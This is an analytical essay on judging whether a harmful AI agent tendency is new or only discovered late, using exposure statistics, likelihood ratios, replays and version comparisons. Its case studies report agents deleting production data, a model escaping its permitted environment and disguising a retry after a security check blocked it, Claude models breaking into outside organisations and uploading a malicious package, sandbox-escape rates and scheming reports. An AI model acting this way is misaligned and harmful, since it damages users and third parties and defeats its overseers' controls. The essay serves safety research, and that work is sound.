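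Automated checks make it easier to keep a record because software can log every action it blocks. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Without the check, the company might not have noticed this failure until it lost those jobs.

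A company could therefore learn of a tendency long before the public does. Suppose the check blocks 89% of harmful proposals, as in the experiment, and staff recognise every one it blocks. In the running example, the median wait for the first internal record is then about three weeks. With d at 0.001 for the public, the median wait for a public report is 14.1 months. If staff recognise only one blocked proposal in 20, the median wait for an internal record is 6.6 months, slightly longer than the 6.2 months for a public report under auto-approve.

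Important blocks are hard to recognise because there are so many others. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block, according to Anthropic. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could produce a figure like Gusto's. Someone has to work out which of the blocked actions would have caused harm before a log of blocks can be evidence of an agent's tendency to take harmful actions.

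### How failures come to light without a prompt

When no prompt appears, someone has to notice the damage, and that depends on how visible it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. The study concerned defective code, but the same difference probably applies to harmful actions. A missing database soon stops an application from working, while a few wrongly changed records may not.

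Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which the system failed while its automated indicators showed no problem. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person looking at the system's output found about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks.

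In one incident, the agent wrote a note that it had finished a task, but put it in a file that the system used for control messages, and the owner received no replies for the next 13 hours. In another, an error message ended up among the assistant's source material, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face that never happened. The failure that went unnoticed longest was in a backup, which did not work for 60 days. Many of the 22 incidents were faults in the surrounding software, so they are better evidence of how failures stay hidden than of how often agents take harmful actions.

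The 70% comes from a single system whose owner set aside half an hour a week to read its output, and most users are unlikely to be so attentive. The sample also excludes anything the tests caught early and failures that were still silent when the study ended, so the true range of delays probably extends beyond 60 days. Wu and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

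Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the automated audit, as it stood before each one, would not have fully caught any of them. With the checks added afterwards, the audit could at least partly block a repeat of 13. If companies also add checks after agent failures, they will become much better at detecting each kind of failure after its first report. The new checks could then produce a cluster of later reports, even if the failure had been just as common before.

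## Telling a new tendency from a late discovery

When every known report of a failure came after a certain model release, how strongly this suggests that the release introduced the tendency depends on how much people had used agents before then without anyone reporting the failure. If most of the use also came after the release, the first reports would probably have come then even if the tendency was older.

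### The likelihood ratio

Let r stand for pq, the chance that one unsupervised action leads to a reported failure. Under the constant-rate hypothesis, r has been the same for as long as people have used agents. Under the onset hypothesis, r was zero until a particular release and has been constant since. Call the total exposure to date E and the exposure since the release E₁, and suppose there have been n reports, all after the release. For any given r, the probability of this record is proportional to

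- rⁿ × exp(−rE) under the constant-rate hypothesis
- rⁿ × exp(−rE₁) under the onset hypothesis

The factor rⁿ accounts for the n reports. The exponential, from the waiting-time formula, is the chance that the rest of the exposure produced no report.

Nobody knows r, so the next step is to average over its possible values. A log-uniform prior treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so r is as likely to lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million as between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. In the calculation, each value of r gets a weight of 1/r. The integral of rⁿ⁻¹ × exp(−rE) over all r is (n − 1)!/Eⁿ, and the onset hypothesis gives the same expression with E₁ in place of E. Dividing the second by the first leaves

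likelihood ratio in favour of onset = (E/E₁)ⁿ

A shorter argument gives the same answer. If r never changed, each report was equally likely to come from any unit of exposure, so the chance that all n reports came after the release is (E₁/E)ⁿ. If the tendency began with the release, that chance is 1.

The result assumes that the reports are independent, that the report probability stayed constant, and that the analyst chose the release before seeing the reports. The table gives the ratio for four releases. In the first three rows, use has doubled every three months for years.

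| Release | Exposure since the release | One report | Three reports | Five reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ago, growing use | 75% | 1.33 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 3 months ago, growing use | 50% | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 1 month ago, growing use | 21% | 4.8 to 1 | 114 to 1 | 2,700 to 1 |
| 6 months ago, flat use for 5 years | 10% | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |

A single report in the six months since a release is therefore almost no evidence of a new tendency if use is growing fast, but fairly good evidence if use has been flat. The ratio multiplies the prior odds of the onset hypothesis. At prior odds of 1 to 10, a ratio of 1.33 raises the probability of onset from 9% to 12%, and a ratio of 1,000 raises it to 99%.

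The ratio can also fall as time passes. When use is growing, a report one month after a release favours onset by 4.8 to 1 on the day it appears. If five more months pass without another report, the ratio drops to 1.33 to 1. The lack of further reports suggests that the failure is rare even with the new model, and if it is that rare, the lack of reports before the release is unsurprising.

With only one report, the choice of prior matters too. A prior that treats all values of r as equally likely, instead of all orders of magnitude, changes the exponent from n to n + 1. One report with 10% of the exposure after the release would give 100 to 1. But that prior puts most of its weight on high failure rates, which is hard to justify for a failure nobody had reported before.

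One confirmed failure from before the release shows that the tendency did not begin with that release, but the release could still have made it stronger. If r had risen tenfold instead of starting from zero, one report would favour the rise over a constant rate by 1.29 to 1 in the table's first row and by 5.3 to 1 in its last. The timing of a few reports can hardly distinguish a new tendency from an old one that became much stronger.

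### Choosing the release afterwards

Analysts usually start from a report and look back for a release that might explain it, and they will nearly always find one because releases are so frequent. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2026 study of the instructions that coding agents send to their models, counted 1,911 eligible releases of five agents before August 25, 2026, or about 380 per agent. These are releases of the software around the model, and changes to that software can also change an agent's behaviour.

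Suppose an agent has had 365 releases over two years, one every two days, while its use doubled every three months. The first report of a failure arrives two days after the latest release. Only 1.5% of the exposure came after that release, so the formula gives 66 to 1 in favour of onset. But a report on almost any other date would have given a similar figure for the release just before it.

The analyst can correct for this by averaging the ratio over every release they could have chosen. If the tendency is equally likely to have begun with any of the 365 releases, the report favours a start at one of them by only 1.9 to 1. Even if it did begin with one of them, there is only about a 10% chance that it began with the latest.

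Counting only major model releases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With eight releases three months apart, and the latest three months before the report, the ratio is 2 to 1 for the latest release and 1.2 to 1 on average. Analysts can make the same mistake when they define the failure. "An agent deletes a live database during a code freeze" has fewer precedents than "an agent damages a system", so a narrow definition chosen after the event can make an old tendency look new.

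### New tasks and better-known failures

The formula also gives the wrong odds if the exposure includes actions that could not have produced the failure. Suppose 10% of all agent actions came after the release, but customers began giving agents access to live databases at about the same time, so 95% of the actions that could have deleted a live database came after the release. Three reports then favour onset by 1.2 to 1, whereas counting all actions would have given 1,000 to 1.

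Better reporting has a similar effect. After the Replit case, someone who lost a database table would recognize an agent failure, where earlier they might have blamed themselves. If the probability of a report rose tenfold at the time of the release, each later action should count ten times as much as an earlier one. The share of exposure after the release then rises from 10% to 53%, and three reports give 7 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. A smaller rise matters much less. If reporting rose 1.7-fold, as discussion of scheming on X did according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, three reports would still give about 250 to 1.

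Reports prompted by a famous case are not independent either, so three of them may give a ratio closer to 10 to 1 than to 1,000 to 1. These reports sometimes describe losses from before the release, so it helps to date each failure by when it happened rather than when someone posted about it.

In principle, an analyst could correct for all of this by weighting each action by its chance of meeting the hazard and the chance that someone would report the failure. But nobody has those weights, so better evidence has to come from looking at what earlier models did.

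### Searching old logs

A developer that has kept records of agent runs can search those from before the release. If it searches both periods in the same way, differences in public reporting don't affect the comparison. One confirmed case in the older logs shows that the failure began no later than the date of that case. If the search finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common the failure could have been, provided that the search would have detected it.

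OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of this kind for a harmless habit. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues looking into the complaints to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, so the rate before the launch was more than a third of the later one. Some of the earlier uses presumably came from ordinary requests, such as fantasy stories, but OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

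OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Responses with this setting therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. If the setting's share of responses had doubled, the overall rate would have risen by about two thirds without any change in the model. An analyst who ignored the settings could have mistaken the setting's growing popularity for a new tendency in the model.

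But in this case the training had also changed the models. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, and during training the use of these words grew even in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. This is much better evidence of a new or stronger tendency than the dates are.

Harmful actions are harder to find in old logs than mentions of goblins. A command that deletes a database looks the same whether or not the user wanted it, so someone has to read the surrounding conversation to tell. Old logs may also leave out what the agent saw before it acted. If a search finds no unwanted deletions, that could mean only that nobody could distinguish them from routine ones.

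### Replaying the situation with older models

Investigators can also put an older model in the situation where a newer one failed. If the older model fails too, and people were using it before the newer one was released, the tendency is not new. Repeated good behaviour from the older model would be evidence that the tendency is new or has become stronger.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "mock replay", in which a different model works through a real case and receives the tool outputs recorded at the time. This stops working when the model does something the original agent didn't. An older model might list the backups before deleting anything, and the recording would contain no output for that command. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) warns that recorded observations are invalid once the model leaves the recorded path. Another model can make up the missing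 outputs, but if they are wrong, the test no longer matches the original situation.

In simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues had both a success and a failure with replay. For GPT-5.4, they used conversations people had held with GPT-5.2. The table gives cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 in the replay | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
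| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Both rates roughly tripled in real use. The replay of old conversations had predicted the rise in invented tool results, so a change in what users asked for is unlikely to explain that rise. But the replay had also predicted a large fall in the browser trick. Anyone who trusted that prediction would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was less prone to the trick and that the rise came from new kinds of requests.

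Williams and colleagues guarded against this mistake by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If a model's rate in such a replay differs from its rate in real use, the replay caused the difference. With a perfect replay environment, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Investigators of an agent failure need the same check. If the model that failed doesn't fail again in the replay, they can learn very little from an older model's good behaviour there.

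These experiments are also evidence that some tendencies do begin with a release. Williams and colleagues report that the browser trick first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied.

The largest published comparison for agents is in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI took 120,000 agent runs from its employees' work with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 continue them with simulated tools. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its rates of misaligned behavior roughly matched those in real use. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories. Both models had the same work, so the increase is hard to attribute to growth in use or to riskier tasks. However, the method can't detect failures as rare as the one in the running example.

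To study a rare failure, investigators have to start from the hazard, as Wang and colleagues did when they rebuilt reported incidents, and then run enough attempts. An older model that fails one time in ten would get through three attempts without a failure 73% of the time, and through 30 attempts 4% of the time. Even after 15 sessions without harm, the failure rate could still be as high as about 20%.

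Rebuilding the situation from a public report is difficult. In 12 of their 108 replication attempts, Wang and colleagues never reproduced the failure. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations, and the reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. Reports also seldom name the model version, so an outsider may not know which models count as older. Chance plays a part even when the record is complete. OpenAI notes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a replayed run may not repeat the same misaligned action.

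### Comparing versions in use at the same time

Software companies often run two versions side by side. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes canary releases, which send a small share of real traffic to the new version, and shadow deployments, which record the new version's outputs without acting on them. Shadow deployments suit agents less well, because an agent's commands aren't executed, so after the first one it has no result to act on.

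Comparing two versions of an agent used in the same month controls for public attention and growth in use. If both versions fail equally often per action, the new one did not introduce the tendency. If the new version fails much more often, it probably introduced or strengthened the tendency, as long as the company assigned users at random. When users choose their version, those with the most ambitious and risky work may switch to the new one first and raise its failure rate.

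Comparing the versions takes a lot of traffic when failures are rare. If both versions have equal traffic and equal failure rates, the chance that five failures all occur with the new one is 1 in 32. If the new version fails once in 10 million actions, it takes an average of 50 million actions to fail five times. At their starting pace, the agents in the running example would need ten months to carry out that many actions on the new version, since it gets half the traffic.

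Users' work may also change during those months. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data used in a comparison can shift during the comparison. This matters if the company moves traffic to the new version gradually. Suppose the new version handles 1% of 10 million actions in the first month and 50% of 10 million in the second, and riskier tasks in the second month raise both versions' failure rate from 1 to 3 per million actions. The versions are equally safe in each month, but over both months combined the new one appears to fail 1.8 times as often as the old one, because nearly all its actions came in the riskier month.

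A side-by-side comparison also measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions. If the new model comes with new instructions and a new database tool, any of the three could cause a higher failure rate. A company would have to change them one at a time to find out which did.

### Test runs of equal size

Running the same tests on several versions of a model keeps shifts in real traffic from affecting the comparison. OpenAI did this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final response to every conversation, and a grading model checked the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. If the rate of one kind jumps from one model to the next, that points to a change in the model. Equal rates are weaker evidence that nothing changed, because WildChat dates from 2023 and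 2024 and may contain few of the situations in which current failures occur.

Comparing two models' overall rates of misbehaviour can mislead if their runs were spread differently across the tests. *Propensity Inference* (2026) counts unsanctioned behaviour by Claude models in 11 test environments. In the two environments where Opus 4.5 misbehaved, it did so in 10% of runs, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 39%. The overall rates were much closer, at 6% of Opus 4.5's 8,307 runs and 9% of Sonnet 4.5's 33,217, because two thirds of Opus 4.5's runs took place in those two environments, compared with 16% of Sonnet 4.5's.

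The same data show how a small sample can make a tendency look new. In another environment, Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in 208 runs, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 123 of 9,844. If Opus 4.5 misbehaved at the same rate as Sonnet 4.5, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 208 runs.

Missing results can distort a comparison too. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a safety filter blocked 30 of the 108 replications and a set-up error left out 15 more. The model caused harm in 12% of sessions on the remaining 63. The fair comparison is with the 15% to 35% for the five models tested earlier on the same 63, not their 18% to 33% on the full set.

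A system may also change while its model's name stays the same. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause. Random variation could also explain the failure, and only repeated runs on both days could have distinguished between the two explanations.

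### When the model, the autonomy and the tasks change together

A sceptic can object that no amount of data on use and failures will settle whether a tendency is new or was only discovered late, because a new release changes how people use agents. If a model is better, people trust it with live systems and let it run for longer. Failures per action then rise at the release, and the data can't show whether the model or the change in work was responsible.

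The objection is correct about usage data. The table shows three invented explanations for the same rise in failures per million runs.

| Explanation | Old model, old tasks | Old model, new tasks | New model, old tasks | New model, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new tasks are riskier | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The new model has a stronger tendency | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the combination is risky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

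Usage data mostly cover the old model on the old tasks and the new model on the new tasks, and the entries in those two columns are the same for all three explanations. The explanations differ in the two middle columns, which investigators can fill by experiment. They can run an older model on a rebuilt incident to fill the second column, and replay old conversations with a new model, as OpenAI has done, to fill the third.

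The combination is the hardest case. OpenAI's long-running model found a way around a restriction where, according to the company, earlier models had given up. If investigators start an older model at the beginning of the same task, it will probably stop early, and the failure will look new. If they start it after the workaround has been found, it may use the workaround too. The later start is the right test if a tendency is defined as what a model does when the situation allows it. A customer deciding whether to upgrade would care more about what happens from the beginning.

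Published results support different explanations. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, differences between incidents accounted for 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, and differences between models for only 2%. That is a good reason to examine the surroundings first, but the study used five current models and incidents chosen to be varied. In the ChatGPT data from Williams and colleagues, the typical rate changed more during one model's use than between models, but the largest changes came between models.

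Investigators can fill in the middle columns only while the older model is still available and someone has a good record of the tasks. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer test it, and a first report that comes later may be impossible to explain.

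## Four recorded cases

Records of real failures rarely include all the evidence these tests need. The four well-documented cases here differ in what their records show about how much agents were used, how often they failed, how likely a failure was to be reported and how earlier models behaved. They do not all support the same reading.

### Data deletion by coding agents

After the Replit deletion of July 2025, agents in other companies' products caused similar losses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe three in their study of posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Claude Code ran a command that deleted an entire production system, including a database with two and a half years of students' submissions. Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's whole D drive without asking for confirmation. Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon's cloud business was using on its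 own systems, decided to delete and rebuild an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The PocketOS deletion followed in April 2026.

If a new release had introduced the tendency each time, several companies would have had to make the same mistake separately within about nine months. That would be less of a coincidence if their products ran on the same model, as in the Claude Code and PocketOS deletions, where both agents ran on Claude.

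Growth in use would be enough to explain the sequence. If use doubled every three months, agents did about seven times as much work between the Replit and PocketOS deletions as in all the time before Replit. With one known case by July 2025 and a constant failure rate, we would expect about seven more by late April 2026. The four later cases are roughly consistent with that estimate, but they are only the ones that became famous, and one early case is too little to estimate a rate reliably.

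The best direct evidence comes from rebuilt incidents. In the rebuilt Replit incident, current models wipe the records in about half of sessions. Older or weaker models repeated 23 other failures that current models avoided. Running the Replit rebuild with models people used in 2024 would better test whether the tendency to wipe records is old.

The Agent Incident Registry is an obvious place to look for earlier deletions. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from incident databases to legal records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of disclosures between 2022 and September 5, 2026. In 92 of these there was no attacker, and in 82 of those the agent itself acted. Of the 82, 44 concern systems other than generative AI, nearly all of them physical machines. The remaining 38 cover all kinds of failure by generative AI agents, so few of the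 records could be an early deletion.

The registry's mix of sources also makes its dates hard to interpret. Of the 487 records, 285 come from security researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness, and only five of those 285 involved actual harm. The date of such a record depends on when someone tested the product and published the result. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the weakness may have existed for some time. One research website supplies 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. That site's choice of what to test therefore influences which weaknesses have early dates.

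Unprovoked deletions are more likely to become public through victims and journalists. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and the disclosure dates they collected vary in precision. They also set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source, and some of these could predate the records they kept. An early deletion in the registry would show that such deletions had begun by then, but finding none would be weak evidence that none had happened.

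Of the 38 unprovoked failures, 33 involved agents acting with partial or full autonomy, and only one involved an agent that needed approval for consequential actions. The experiments with inattentive users make it unlikely that approval prevents nearly all such failures. The count may be low because agents that ask for approval do less work, or because someone who clicked "approve" on a deletion is reluctant to report it publicly.

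On balance, the evidence suggests that the tendency behind the deletions existed before July 2025 and led to more of them as agents gained access to more live data. The evidence is too weak to separate general growth in use from growth in risky set-ups.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The evidence for a real change is stronger in a case that OpenAI published on July 20, 2026. The company had allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, and the company paused access. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the case, so the first internal report came at least several weeks before the public one.

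One failure happened on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its permitted environment and then making the submission publicly. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check stopped it, it disguised its next attempt.

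OpenAI says that earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission. If they faced the same task under the same restrictions, neither growth in use nor riskier work explains the difference. This model's limited use also suggests a new tendency. OpenAI gives no figures for use, but suppose this model accounted for 10% of the occasions on which OpenAI's agents had met such a restriction. Two independent failures, both by this model, would then favour a new tendency by 100 to 1. The ratio should be somewhat lower because the failures are what drew attention to this model.

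An earlier failure of this kind would probably have become known. Other participants saw the GitHub submission, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In the other task, the model told the user that it was bypassing the security check. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that a model might also leave its environment for reasons it does not announce, and nobody would hear about those cases.

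OpenAI describes the earlier models ambiguously, saying that they would simply stop when they met such limits but also that they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities". The willingness to get round a restriction is new if the earlier models stopped without looking for vulnerabilities, but if they looked and failed, only the skill or persistence is new. OpenAI does not say how many times earlier models attempted the benchmark. Even ten attempts without an escape would be compatible with an escape rate of up to 26%.

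The length of the runs may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. An older model might also have forgotten the instruction about Slack if it had run for as long.

This record suggests a real change in behaviour, most clearly in persistence. It doesn't show whether an older model would have used the same way out if it had known about it.

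OpenAI later replayed some of the situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. In one case the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A failed command like that could easily go unreported in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day.

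Among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest happened in April. In these tests, the model had to break into a simulated target and find hidden information. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open.

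The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Also during these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

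Someone can also notice a failure without recognising its importance. According to Casar, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between its models in late May. Nobody escalated the observation, and the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack almost two months later.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed it in September. The date of the first known incident moved back by about three months, and the time from first occurrence to detection rose from about three months to seven.

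A reader who used the July disclosure to date the tendency to Opus 4.7 would have had to revise that date within six weeks. The date also depends on how one defines the failure. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The January incident is the earliest known break-in at an outside organisation, but not the earliest known case of a model knowingly attacking a real target.

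Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four suggests that the search catches at least 47% of similar cases, so it may still have missed some. Anthropic had run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, but Casar complained that it had not said which period or models the original 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, the lack of known incidents before January 2026 is hard to interpret.

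Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six attacked the same company in the same exercise, so it is safer to count three independent events. That gives a 95% range of about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 228,000 runs. The rate must be much higher in runs where the simulated target is unreachable and the model can mistake a real system for it. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That could be because METR's tests presented fewer such opportunities, rather than because the models behaved better.

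Anthropic built three sets of simulated tests to compare models in the same kind of situation. In the first, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted targets. In the second, finishing a coding task required the model to probe or break the limits of its sandbox. The third imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face, which none of Anthropic's production models carried out. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved in the hacking exercise and the coding tasks.

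| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The older models' results are strong evidence that the tendency did not begin with Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions almost four times as often as Opus 4.6. Growth in use can't explain that difference, because the models faced the same scenarios. Attempts to leave the sandbox were most common with Sonnet 4.6 and generally became rarer in newer models.

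These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model had also expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake.

Replays of the real incidents gave less consistent results. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to its plan and tested nine models from that point. Mythos 5 held back least often, about 23% of the time, compared with about 80% for Opus 4.8 and 100% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. But in a replay of a different incident, Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time and the newer Opus 5 almost never did. Each replay covered only one turn, and the model was often continuing from actions another model had taken.

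There is further evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, it tried to attack a real project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

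Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It says earlier models had shown milder forms of both problems, so the incidents were more severe but not a new kind of failure. The January incident and the tests of older models support this description, though a company has an obvious interest in describing a failure as familiar.

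The first report in this case came when it did because another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. Earlier models already had the tendency, but it was much stronger in Mythos 5.

### Scheming reports on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, studied many companies' systems. They collected about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model filtered these down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After the researchers removed duplicates, 698 incidents scored at least 5.

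Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, while negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

The number of posts measures how much people write about a subject, which can change even when agent use doesn't. A developer can leave ten agents running overnight without posting anything, while one famous failure can lead to thousands of posts without any additional agent use. Dividing incidents by posts therefore gives the share of posts with good evidence of scheming, which rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, rather than a failure rate per action.

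Growth in use and attention together could explain the whole increase in incidents. The first and last months of the study were about four months apart. If use doubled every three months, it grew 2.5-fold in that time. If people also became 1.7 times as likely to report a failure, incidents would rise 4.3-fold at a constant failure rate, which is close to the observed 4.9. If use instead grew as fast as the number of Codex users did in early 2026, a constant failure rate would have produced a 6.2-fold rise, so the smaller observed rise would mean that the failure rate fell. These figures are rough, since many of the incidents involved chatbots rather than agents. The data are compatible with a rising, constant or falling failure rate.

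The increase may also depend on the quality of the posts. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that qualified. If people began to post clearer screenshots, some incidents that would previously have scored 4 would now count.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that the increase could come from a stronger propensity to scheme, wider or heavier use of agents, or changes in reporting, and they say their method cannot reliably track changes in propensity. They also claim that some behaviours previously known mainly from experiments happen in real use. In one incident, an agent pretended to be a different model for seven hours. If the earlier experiments measured the same tendency, they provided evidence of it before these reports did, though the researchers acknowledge that some experiments may have encouraged the behaviour.

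### A comparison with self-driving cars

Nobody can check the posts on X against a complete record of agent failures. Abraham and colleagues made a similar check for self-driving cars, comparing the news-based AI Incident Database with California's collision reports (ICML 2026). The two sources put the risk in the same phase in 15.3% of the 85 months compared, while chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. This gives a kappa of 0.062, which is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7).

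The database had no incidents in 46 of those months (54%), although companies reported at least one collision to California every month. Reporting delays do not seem to explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, but the correlation never became statistically significant.

This result doesn't directly apply to X, where people can report a failure within minutes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they identified on X. But a source with more incidents can still give a misleading trend if people become more or less willing to post.

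Abraham and colleagues also studied deepfakes. Recorded incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the researchers adjusted for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the increase in risk appeared to begin about a year earlier, in March 2022. They estimated popularity from the number of GitHub users who had starred the software, which is only a crude measure of use.

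For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues had a better measure of exposure, miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, monthly incidents hardly changed while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the number of incidents to the amount of driving rather than to rising risk. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

When they read the incident reports as experts, they also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. The same assumption would be risky for AI agents, since Mythos 5 was much more likely than Opus 4.6, 4.7 or 4.8 to take severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises.

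## What a clean record supports in a safety case

AI developers make a similar assumption when they cite the good behaviour of earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe. This evidence usually forms part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. Anthropic writes in its sketches of AI safety cases that a case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

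The track-record argument has four premises:

1. Earlier models did a great deal of work.
2. Nobody observed the failure in question.
3. Somebody would probably have noticed if it had happened.
4. The new model is similar to the earlier ones, and people will use it in similar ways.

If all four hold, the new model is unlikely to fail in that way. The first three concern exposure, reports and the report probability, so the waiting-time formula applies to them. The fourth needs separate evidence about how the developer trained the new model and what its users will let it do.

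### Anthropic's continuity argument

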